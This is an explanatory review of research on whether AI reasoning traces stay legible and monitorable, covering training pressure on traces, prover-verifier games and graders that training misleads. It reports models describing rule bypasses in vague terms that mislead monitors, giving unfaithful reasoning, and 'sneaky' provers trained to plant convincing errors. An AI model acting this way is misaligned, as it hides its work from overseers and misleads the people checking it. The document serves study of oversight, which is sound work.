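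The sceptics' best objection is that the theory may be untestable. If an illegible trace counts as evidence of drift, and a legible one as a sign that the developer intervened, then no trace can count against the theory. The reply is that the theory predicts drift in training runs where nobody intervened. That prediction is testable in principle, but outsiders can rarely test it because developers seldom disclose what they do to traces.

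Vocabulary changed in at least one large training run, in a way that could mislead a monitor. It is still unclear whether this happens by default. Finding out would require checkpoints from several developers and a full account of the training pressure on each trace. The two sides disagree less in practice than their tone suggests. The first side doesn't claim that models invent a new language or that drift is unavoidable, and it thinks there are probably remedies that take little effort.

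### Pressure that developers put on traces

Much of the dispute is about Anthropic's Claude models, whose traces were notably more legible than those of R1, R1-Zero and QwQ in Jose's comparison. The sceptics had taken this as a sign that a good starting point keeps traces readable, but it has since emerged that Anthropic exposed traces to its training signals several times.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the cases. In the largest case, a technical error gave the reward function access to about 8% of the traces from Claude Mythos Preview's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic's oversight also covered the traces of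 the older Claude Opus 4, apparently after a miscommunication.

Knowing that a grader saw a reasoning trace is not enough to determine how the trace affected the reward. Even without instructions about the trace, the grader may mark down reasoning that sounds confused or improper. That would push the model towards tidy English, but it could equally teach the model to leave out what the grader penalizes, which is the main argument for leaving traces ungraded. Redwood Research worries mainly about these omissions, because they mean a clean trace is no longer good evidence that the model had nothing to hide.

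Models can also pick up the style of their reasoning traces from earlier models. According to a contributor to the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, Anthropic applied some pressure to traces before its 4.5 series, then stopped, but trained later models on text from the earlier ones. If this account is right, grading one model's traces can shape a later model's traces even if the developer doesn't grade the later ones. The same contributor notes that Claude traces are usually much shorter than o3's, which leaves less room for odd habits.

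OpenAI's practice has varied. Its safety training for o3 acted directly on the reasoning trace by having the model imitate examples. Traces from its GPT-5 models are much closer to ordinary helpful English, which some researchers take as a sign of further pressure on the traces, though nobody outside the company can confirm it. For most other developers, including Google and xAI, the public record is not detailed enough to show whether their readable traces came from intervention or arose without it.

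### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could finish a reasoning model's work, because asking an AI judge whether a trace looks readable will not reveal a missing step. They took problems that the reasoning model had solved, split each trace into sentences, and gave the weaker model the problem with only the first part of the trace. They recorded whether it reached the right answer by continuing from there, then repeated the test with longer and longer portions.

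Transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy over all these portions. If μ(x) is its accuracy after seeing the first x percent of a trace, and X is the set of percentages tested, then

transfer utility = (1 / |X|) · Σ μ(x)

For example, suppose a weak model solves 20% of the problems after seeing a quarter of each trace, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 80% after the whole trace. The transfer utility over those four points is 50%. A trace that saves all its useful content for the last line would score much lower, even if the weak model always succeeded at the end. (The actual experiment used steps of 2%.)

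The test covered 12 open models on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, for a total of 84,396 traces. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which had special training in reasoning. The team left out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of their traces.

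The headline finding is that the most accurate and the most concise models have the lowest transfer utility. Accuracy and transfer utility have a rank correlation of −0.39, on a scale where −1 means opposite orders and 0 means no relation. The individual results are less tidy:

| Model | Average accuracy | Rank for transfer utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
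| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

The two most accurate models, both from OpenAI, rank low. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranks first, and DeepSeek-R1 is close behind. The model with the shortest traces, Gemma-3-12B, ranks in the middle.

Kimi ranked first partly because its traces tend to state the answer before the end, so the weak model can copy it. When Roytburg and colleagues counted only the portions before the answer appeared, Kimi fell from first to sixth in mathematics, from second to ninth in science, and from first to fourth on the logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 is the better counterexample because it stayed in the top three in all three areas.

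The correlation depends on how it is calculated and which models are included. Using only the 12 models' average ranks, it is about −0.17, and without OpenAI's two models it becomes positive, at about 0.3. The published figure combines the three subjects and partly reflects differences between them. The reasoning models averaged lower scores on the science questions than on the logic puzzles (about 50% against 57%), but transfer utility was higher for science (0.55 against 0.48). The published margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling traces from the same models, so it doesn't measure how much the result might change with 12 different models.

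A length cap may also have contributed. Each model had 8,192 tokens for its trace and answer together, and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 on the science questions. Models that write long traces may have lost marks for not finishing. Long traces also tend to have high transfer utility, so the cap could lower the accuracy of the models that help a weak reader most. Adjusting for average length barely changes the correlation (−0.37), but an average doesn't show how many traces hit the limit.

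The link with length is much stronger, at 0.68. Part of it comes from the method, because half of a long trace contains far more text than half of a short one. But the ranking changes only moderately after adjusting for length, so the content matters too. The result supports the idea that concise traces leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. It can't show that training caused this, because the 12 models differ in much more than their rewards.

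### Finishing a trace and finding its errors

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether weak models could spot mistakes in a trace, which is a different task from continuing a correct one. They asked the weak models to judge whether whole traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces came from problems that most of the reasoning models had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro made others by planting an error in a correct trace and carrying it through to a wrong answer.

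In mathematics, models with higher transfer utility were easier to check. On the problems that most models failed, Phi-3-Mini accepted 65% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong traces, 27% of Kimi's and 19% of DeepSeek-R1's. This comparison is unfair because a more accurate model tends to fail on harder problems. Planted errors allow a fairer comparison, and with these Phi-3-Mini accepted 23% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong traces, 12% of Kimi's and 17% of DeepSeek-R1's.

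Elsewhere the advantage was smaller or disappeared. On the logic puzzles with planted errors, Phi-3-Mini wrongly flagged fewer correct traces when transfer utility was higher, but it did not catch more of the incorrect ones. On the science questions, it did little better than chance overall, and its performance had no reliable link with transfer utility once the team controlled for length.

On the science questions that most models failed, Phi-3-Mini flagged 35% of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong traces, but only 2.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and none of Kimi's, although the latter two models had among the highest transfer utility in science. A weak reader can redo a sum but can't work out a chemistry fact it never learned, so a thorough, orderly argument from a false fact may be more convincing.

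Ordinary reward models do not seem to give higher scores to traces that help a weaker model. The team used three of them, including one that scores each step separately, to score traces on 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved. The scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility (between −0.09 and −0.05). Training against these reward models would therefore do little to make a model keep the steps that a weaker model needs, though the experiment did not test this. It also did not involve human readers, who may need different steps from the ones that help a small language model.

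### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 system card that also covers Claude Mythos 5, describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. Even if Claude models did inherit a plain style from their predecessors, their traces have still become harder to read.

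OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more detail, though it mainly measures monitorability, which is how well a second model (the monitor) can infer from the trace what the first one did. In one kind of test, the evaluators add a hint to the prompt, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint affected the answer. In another, the monitor has to detect whether the first model cheated on a programming task.

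Astra's traces were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they were shorter. More of them were empty or nearly empty, and the shorter traces left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, most of the difference disappeared.

Wording accounted for a smaller part. On programming tasks that were impossible under the stated rules, Astra often described its workaround as normal modularization (dividing code into parts), while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the restriction. OpenAI calls Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible, but does not treat it as proof of deliberate concealment. In some other tests, added information changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace seemed independent of that information. Such a trace can mislead even when it is readable, so the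 problem is faithfulness.

OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading of traces caused these changes. It found that Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that such a model may now manage tasks about ten times as long as before in this way, measured by how long a person would need. A model that needs fewer written steps can leave out more of them without lowering its score. OpenAI has not established that this is why the traces shrank, but this explanation fits the pattern better than strange vocabulary does, and the company found no sign of hidden codes.

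On two of the tests, however, Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that never saw the trace could more easily tell what had influenced the answer.

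## Training a model to be checkable, and what it costs

Developers can reward a model for correct work that a weaker model accepts, rather than only for right answers or a judge's approval, while training the weaker model to be harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tried this on the same grade-school problems. People could judge the resulting model's solutions about as well as the starting model's, but the resulting model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness.

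### A game between a prover and a verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original game, which is played by two small neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for correctly answering a yes-or-no question that is too hard for it alone. The more powerful prover sends the verifier a message and is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. The message is therefore helpful when the correct answer is yes and misleading when it is no, so the verifier has to learn which messages it can check for itself.

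In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign while seeing only part of it. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. When there was no blue plus, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and searched for messages that would fool it. They found almost none, whereas a verifier trained with an always-helpful prover was fooled every time.

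The researchers froze the verifier because its accuracy during training can be misleading. The prover's messages may contain a pattern that goes with false claims, and a verifier can score well by spotting that pattern without checking anything.

The order of play also matters. If the prover fixes its strategy first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in the messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. When the verifier fixes its judging rule first, the prover does best by satisfying that rule, which means supplying real proofs when it can. The verifier must also choose the rule before it sees the question, because otherwise it could pick "always say yes" or "always say no" to match the answer.

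### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to problems with many possible answers. The prover π writes a solution z to a problem x. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier fully accepts the solution and 0 if it fully rejects it. The prover is checkable by that verifier if both of these conditions hold:

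- **Completeness:** for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in the same model family and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

The definition requires that the prover always write correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and that no similar model can get an incorrect solution past the verifier (soundness). Completeness is needed because a verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless.

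The definition is based only on the final answer, not the reasoning, as was the scoring of the contractors' judgments. It also gives no assurance against a prover from a more powerful family.

The theorem behind the method concerns a game in which the verifier commits to its rule first and the prover then plays two roles, a helpful one that should write correct solutions and a sneaky one that should write incorrect ones. A solution that fits its role must always get a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward must increase with the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues prove that under these conditions, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. For example, if some wrong solution could still fool the verifier, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it.

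Real models don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows the prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but a language model samples its text at random and can represent only some rules. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error, which a small model may not be able to do. Even if a good equilibrium exists, training may not find it.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, prove that equilibria in Anil and colleagues' game may not correspond to reliable proofs if the restrictions on the players' strategies are removed. Their own version of the game uses the verifier's worst-case error instead of its average error, which matters because a verifier with a low average error can still fail every time on one rare trick.

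Kirchner and colleagues therefore aimed only for a prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier with a low false positive rate against a limited set of attacks.

### One round of training

In the main experiment, the verifier was a smaller model from the same GPT-4 family as the prover, and its pre-training had used about a thousandth as much computation. The team split the training problems in half so that the two models never trained on the same problem. Each round then had four steps:

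1. Collect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. Train a fresh copy of the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect solutions to the same problem.
3. Train a fresh copy of the prover with reinforcement learning. The prompt assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and in the sneaky role asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
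4. Stop when the sneaky role's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones, and add the new solutions to the collection for the next round.

The verifier's score, V, can be any number. If a correct solution scores V₁ and an incorrect one V₂, the training in step 2 increases σ(V₁ − V₂), where σ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that the correct solution is the better one. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

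Only the collection of solutions carries over from round to round. Each new verifier trains on the tricks that fooled the previous one, so the prover has to find new tricks. No person rates how clear the solutions are, but the method needs the right answer to every training problem.

### The reward that worked best

The team tried three rewards for the prover and got the best results with one it calls signed relative convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. Let V′ be a solution's verifier score minus the average score for the batch. The reward is then:

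- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative, whether or not the solution is correct.

Here is the calculation for four solutions with invented scores that average 0.5. (In practice each role has its own batch.)

| Solution | Verifier score | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
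| Correct, above average | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect, above average | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct, below average | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect, below average | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than a convincing wrong one. This violates the theorem's condition that solutions that fit their role always get a higher reward than those that don't. Kirchner and colleagues chose this to prioritize convincingness over correctness.

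They also tried a reward that follows the theorem more closely. It gives the verifier's score to any solution that fits the role and −2 to any that doesn't. With this reward, later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. The team suspects that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier learned to recognize which role wrote a solution instead of finding the error, much like the "tell" that Anil and colleagues had warned about.

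To test this, the team trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. With the theorem-based reward, the model could tell the roles apart throughout training. With signed relative convincingness, its predictions were almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. This may be because the flat penalty pushes both roles towards whatever style convinces the verifier, leaving fewer superficial differences for the verifier to use.

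### Subtler errors and a tougher verifier

Some early sneaky solutions were absurd. One was for a problem about how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after a seller sold 60% of them. The solution discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and pressure from the seller's relatives, and concluded that 120 glasses "would only be 40%".

The error is much harder to find in a solution from late in the third round. Two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet, a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, and they split the cost equally. The solution adds the areas correctly but miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, then rounds up to 4 gallons, for a cost of $100 each. Only the division is wrong. The correct result is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and pay $75 each.

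But the improvement was uneven. In another solution from the same stage, November has 11 days, yet the verifier also gave it a high score. To measure the overall trend, the team had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, which is consistent with solutions that are mostly sound but have one bad step.

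The verifier also became harder to fool. At the end of each round, the team trained separate provers to attack it, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps each prover needed to find a weakness. The count generally rose with each round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by pre-training computation. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round.

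In another test, the team gave the verifier equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions by the helpful prover and checked whether the solution it scored highest was correct. Later verifiers chose correctly more often. This is good evidence of progress towards soundness, although a stronger or more inventive attack might still have worked.

### What people could judge

The contractors who had judged the baseline's solutions also judged the helpful prover's, with the same 45-second limit. They became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as legible to them as the starting model's, even though the prover solved many more problems.

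OpenAI illustrates the style with the problem about Shawna's father. The starting model writes that Shawna is "3² = 9" years old, which is right but doesn't show where the two threes come from. After five rounds, the helpful prover writes that Aliya is 3, then that Shawna is three times as old, and then multiplies 3 by 3. The solution is longer, but a reader can compare each line with the question.

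This is the study's most encouraging result, because nobody had trained the prover on human judgments of clarity. The small verifier stood in for a hurried person, and what made solutions easier for the verifier to check seems to have helped people too.

In this test, however, the incorrect solutions that contractors saw were the helpful prover's mistakes, not the sneaky prover's work. The test therefore shows that people could catch ordinary errors, but not that they could catch errors that training has made as convincing as possible, which soundness requires.

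The team showed people the sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot study, which had design flaws. Ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high but fell in later rounds. The errors may have become harder for people to spot too, but the contractors may also have grown tired. The paper's abstract reports this decline alongside the main human result without mentioning that it comes from the pilot.

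If the fall is real, it would support the idea that small verifiers resemble human readers, but it would also mean that training had made the model increasingly good at misleading people. The helpful and sneaky provers are a single model with different prompts, so anyone who deployed the helpful one would also be deploying a model with practice at hiding errors. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training provers to be persuasive could contribute to the manipulation of people.

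### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct. Kim and Lee put the checkable model's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that checkability training improved accuracy about half as much as correctness-only training did, which would put the starting model at around 40%.

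Whether the gain in legibility is worth the loss in accuracy depends on what readers do with the solutions. If nobody checks them, the checkable model gives 20 more wrong answers in every 100. But suppose, with invented figures, that readers accept 90% of the checkable model's correct solutions and 15% of its incorrect ones, compared with 65% and 35% for the more accurate model. Out of 100 problems, readers would accept 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones from the checkable model, and 52 right and 7 wrong from the more accurate one. The extra legibility would then slightly more than make up for the lost accuracy.

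Several features of the experiment could have made the tax larger than necessary. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. The reward also penalized correct solutions as heavily as wrong ones when the verifier gave them low scores, which could discourage sound but unusual methods. Kirchner and colleagues also think their estimate of the trade-off may be too pessimistic, because the prover's working was also its explanation, which left no room for rough notes.

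### When checkability training failed

Whether the method worked depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover. It worked similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly said it would introduce "useful concepts", converted the ages into dollars, and answered 385. A verifier that weak may be unable to tell good solutions from bad, so its approval gives the prover little guidance.

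When the verifier was as large as the prover, training failed in a different way. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Another possible reason is that a large verifier can solve the problem without help, so the prover gains little by explaining the steps. The team couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause of either failure. The human data on the same-size verifier also come from the flawed pilot.

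The team also tested a simpler scheme with no roles, in which the prover's reward was just the verifier's score. Each round continued until the prover exploited the verifier so thoroughly that its accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier then trained on the resulting solutions. This resembles ordinary training against a reward model that developers update from time to time.

The simpler scheme made the verifiers somewhat harder to fool, but contractors' accuracy didn't differ significantly over three rounds. Those accuracy figures also come from the pilot, which could easily have missed a modest improvement with a group of ten, and practice or fatigue could have hidden one. There is therefore no good evidence that rewarding convincingness alone helps people, though the result doesn't show that it fails to.

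### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with training a model to be checkable. They trained one model, the solver, only to get correct answers. A second model, the translator, takes the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it.

The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it is given the true answer and must write a convincing argument for a different one. Kim and Lee removed correctness from the definition of completeness, so the verifier must accept the translator's solution if it is correct. This is sensible because a model can get some problems wrong and still write checkable solutions to the rest. They prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases where the translator keeps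 the solver's answer and the system is complete and sound.

They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, for the verifier. For comparison, they also trained a single prover to solve and explain at once, in their own version of the original game. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
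| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. But any translator that copies answers reliably would achieve this, even if it explained them badly. To tell whether the outputs became checkable without losing accuracy, we would also need to measure how many of the correct answers now had explanations that a weaker reader could verify.

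The 22.3% is also a weak basis for comparison. Kim and Lee's version of the original game used different models, a different training algorithm and different prompts, and it gave the sneaky prover the true answer. The single prover had to write its explanation without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of the tax. It also appears to have started each round from the untrained model, whereas the translator received solutions from a solver already trained for correctness. A fairer test would start the single prover from the trained solver and let it reason before writing its explanation.

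### What a good translation can leave out

Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, though they observe that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. Those changes don't guarantee that a translation is easier to check, as their printed example shows. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The translation from the eighth round calculates 126 for today and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the final sum, 42 + 126, which the earlier, wordier version included.

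The sneaky translation from the same round also calculates 42 and 126, but it gives 126 as the answer. The two texts are almost identical until the last line, and neither contains the step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. An adult can easily do that sum, but in a harder proof the error could lie in a similar gap.

The theoretical game handles the solver's mistakes in a more troubling way. A faithful translator must keep a wrong answer and gets a higher reward for making it convincing. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both roles are then trying to trick the verifier.

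Kim and Lee's practical reward only partly corrects this. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average score is penalized by that score, while one with a below-average score is penalized by 2. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and Kim and Lee rescale the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so no score can exceed about 1.7. The unconvincing version therefore always earns less than the convincing one, but a reader who wants to catch the solver's mistakes needs it to earn more.

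"Faithful" here also means only that the translator keeps the solver's final answer. The translator doesn't have to show how the solver found that answer, and the solver's own working can still drift as far as before.

Translation is safer in formal mathematics. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a model to shorten Lean proofs that other systems have completed. The model cut proof length by an average of 87% on one set of problems and 57% on a harder set. Unlike ordinary prose, the shortened proofs can be rechecked in Lean, so the rewriting can't introduce a logical error unnoticed.

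### Harder tasks and human mistakes

Nobody appears to have repeated the human tests of checkability training or the correctness-only baseline, but researchers have tried related methods on harder tasks, mostly with AI models as the readers.

Hammond and Adam-Day used programming problems from APPS, as Wen and colleagues had. For each problem they took one correct program and one with a planted bug, usually a change of a few characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. In the best versions of the game, the verifier could question the prover over several turns, and its accuracy rose by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. This suggests that the approach extends beyond school arithmetic, but the gain is modest, and it is weak evidence that a programmer would find the exchange useful.

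In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write competition proofs, using a verifier's score as the main part of the reward. Mathematicians had first graded a set of proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier learned to predict these grades. But it could predict a low grade correctly while listing faults that didn't exist, so the team trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real and included its judgment in the verifier's reward.

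The proof writer also had to assess its own proof. Its reward gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the quality of the self-assessment a weight of 0.24, so it could receive a higher reward for admitting a fault than for falsely claiming success. Using a large amount of computation, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

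That performance is hard to reconcile with the idea that making reasoning checkable always reduces accuracy. But in proof writing, the explanation is part of what makes an answer correct, so accuracy and checkability conflict less than when only a final number counts. The verifier was also about as capable as the proof writer, and the training had no sneaky role. Experts graded whether the proofs were correct, but did not grade how easily a weaker reader could check them.

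Without special training, a model's acceptance of an answer can be a poor guide to whether it is right on very hard questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro question GPT-5.5 about its answers to 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Gemini accepted 52% of the answers without any revision, and 59% of these were right, compared with 31% of the rest. In engineering, where there were only 25 questions, the accepted answers were less accurate than the others.

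Human verifiers also make mistakes, which the usual definitions of completeness and soundness ignore. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out which guarantees still hold when a person questions a model through a series of small checks and rejects the claim as soon as one fails. Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

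Suppose, with invented figures, that a properly performed check exposes a false claim half the time, and that a person performs each check properly 95% of the time. In the worst case, every mistake lets a false claim pass that check, so its chance of passing is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.525. If the model answers every question adequately and every mistake on a true claim leads to rejection, the results are:

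| Checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.525⁵ ≈ 4% | 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% |
| 10 | 0.525¹⁰ ≈ 0.2% | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |

Fatigue makes the trade-off worse because later checks are less reliable than earlier ones. Breaking a solution into small steps can help if each step becomes much easier to judge, but it creates more chances for error. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which the smaller checks are worthwhile. Applying these conditions requires knowing how often people make mistakes on each kind of check, but the team's simulations used only AI models.

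## What happens when the experts who re-grade are misled

Developers rely on specialists to judge whether a rubric grader can be trusted. But the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment judged code less reliably after the model had been trained, and the same could happen to specialists. If it does, the specialists can report success even though the outputs are no better.

### How developers check a grader

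The full procedure has four steps:

1. Specialists and the grader judge the same sample of outputs, and the developers measure how often they agree.
2. If they agree often enough, the developers use the grader's scores as the reward.
3. The policy trains, and its outputs change.
4. Specialists judge outputs from a later checkpoint, and the developers compare their verdicts with the grader's again.

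Step 4 is needed because a grader that stays the same can become unreliable as the outputs it grades change. Its verdicts match people's less and less often, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. The paper proposes that developers regularly collect human verdicts and adjust the grader's instructions so that its verdicts match them.

Specialists are expensive, so published work often uses another model for step 4. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, compares graders with doctors on 200 individual rubric decisions. It also re-scores the trained model's outputs with different AI graders. The gain held up, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't fully rule out a bias in the reward. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks how many criteria the training grader credits but a stronger model from a different family rejects. Checking this often can catch a problem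 early, but the stronger model may have its own blind spots.

Whoever does the re-grading, the comparison treats their verdicts as the truth.

### Approval can rise while nothing improves

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 outputs at an early checkpoint and 1,000 at a late one, and 400 are correct each time. Specialists accept an assumed 80% of the correct outputs. Suppose also that they accept wrong outputs at the same rates as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study, 29.6% before training and 47.9% after it.

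| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 320 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 178 of 600 | 287 of 600 |
| All outputs accepted | 49.8% | 60.7% |
| Accepted outputs that are correct | 64.3% | 52.7% |

The model is no more accurate than before, but approval has risen by 11 percentage points. Developers who assumed that the specialists were as reliable as before would calculate that the model's accuracy had risen from 40% to about 62%, the accuracy that would produce 60.7% approval at the old false positive rate. Almost half of the approved outputs are now wrong.

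Comparing the specialists' grades with the grader's doesn't expose the problem. Suppose the grader accepts 50% of the wrong outputs, including all of the 47.9% that the specialists accept. They then disagree on only 2.1% of the wrong outputs, even though each accepts about half of them.

Agreement can even improve because the specialists have got worse. If the grader had accepted the same share of wrong outputs at the early checkpoint, specialists who accepted 29.6% of the wrong outputs, again all ones the grader also accepted, would have agreed with it on only 79.6%. The developers would see agreement rise from about 80% to 98% and conclude that the grader had become more trustworthy.

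A better grader would look worse if it were judged by how often it agreed with the specialists. If a grader accepted only 10% of the wrong outputs, and the specialists also accepted all of those, it would agree with the late specialists on 62.1% of the wrong outputs. Developers who adjusted the grader to match the specialists would be teaching it the specialists' mistakes.

These figures assume the worst case, in which the specialists' mistakes overlap completely with the grader's. If the two made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only about half of the wrong outputs, and the developers would know that something was wrong. Re-grading therefore works well against tricks that fool only the grader but fails against those that also fool the specialists.

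Experts probably make some of the same mistakes as training graders. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians, 135 in total, judged the same answers from 11 models, with each group making 82,500 rubric decisions. Some of their sharpest disagreements involved answers that were broadly plausible but left things implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a training grader had wrongly given credit, and in about a third of them the grader had treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. A policy that learns to exploit this weakness would write the kind of answer that physicians also judge least reliably.

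### Where graders and experts part ways

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models re-graded the outputs. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the criteria. Of the criteria that the weak grader newly credited during training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% at the start of the medical run and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

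A check against human experts did little to predict this difference. Medical and science experts had made roughly 3,200 rubric decisions in each field, and Mahmoud and colleagues scored every grader against those decisions on a scale from 0 to 100. The weak grader scored only 4 to 6 points below the stronger one. Yet in training it gave about seven times as many wrong credits, because the policy kept finding more cases where the grader erred. The experts had judged outputs from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the model in training, so the study doesn't show how well they would have judged outputs from the late checkpoints.

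The direction of a grader's errors matters as well as their number. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared a grader's scores with experts' scores and found that the grader overrated 10.8% of proofs by more than a point and underrated 12.2%. Such errors nearly cancel in an average, but they wouldn't cancel in training, because training makes the kinds of proof that the grader overrates more common. Some of the overrated proofs closely followed the rubric's structure, with the expected sections and lemmas, but their central claim was false.

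Experts can also apply a rubric correctly and still approve a worse answer, if the rubric leaves out what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained medical model with the one trained against the stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for containing something, and very little went to penalizing errors. The result partly reflects the instructions for judging without the rubric, which told the judges to count false claims and mark down long lists that contained mistakes. Even so, a specialist who checks only the rubric's criteria could easily miss the decline.

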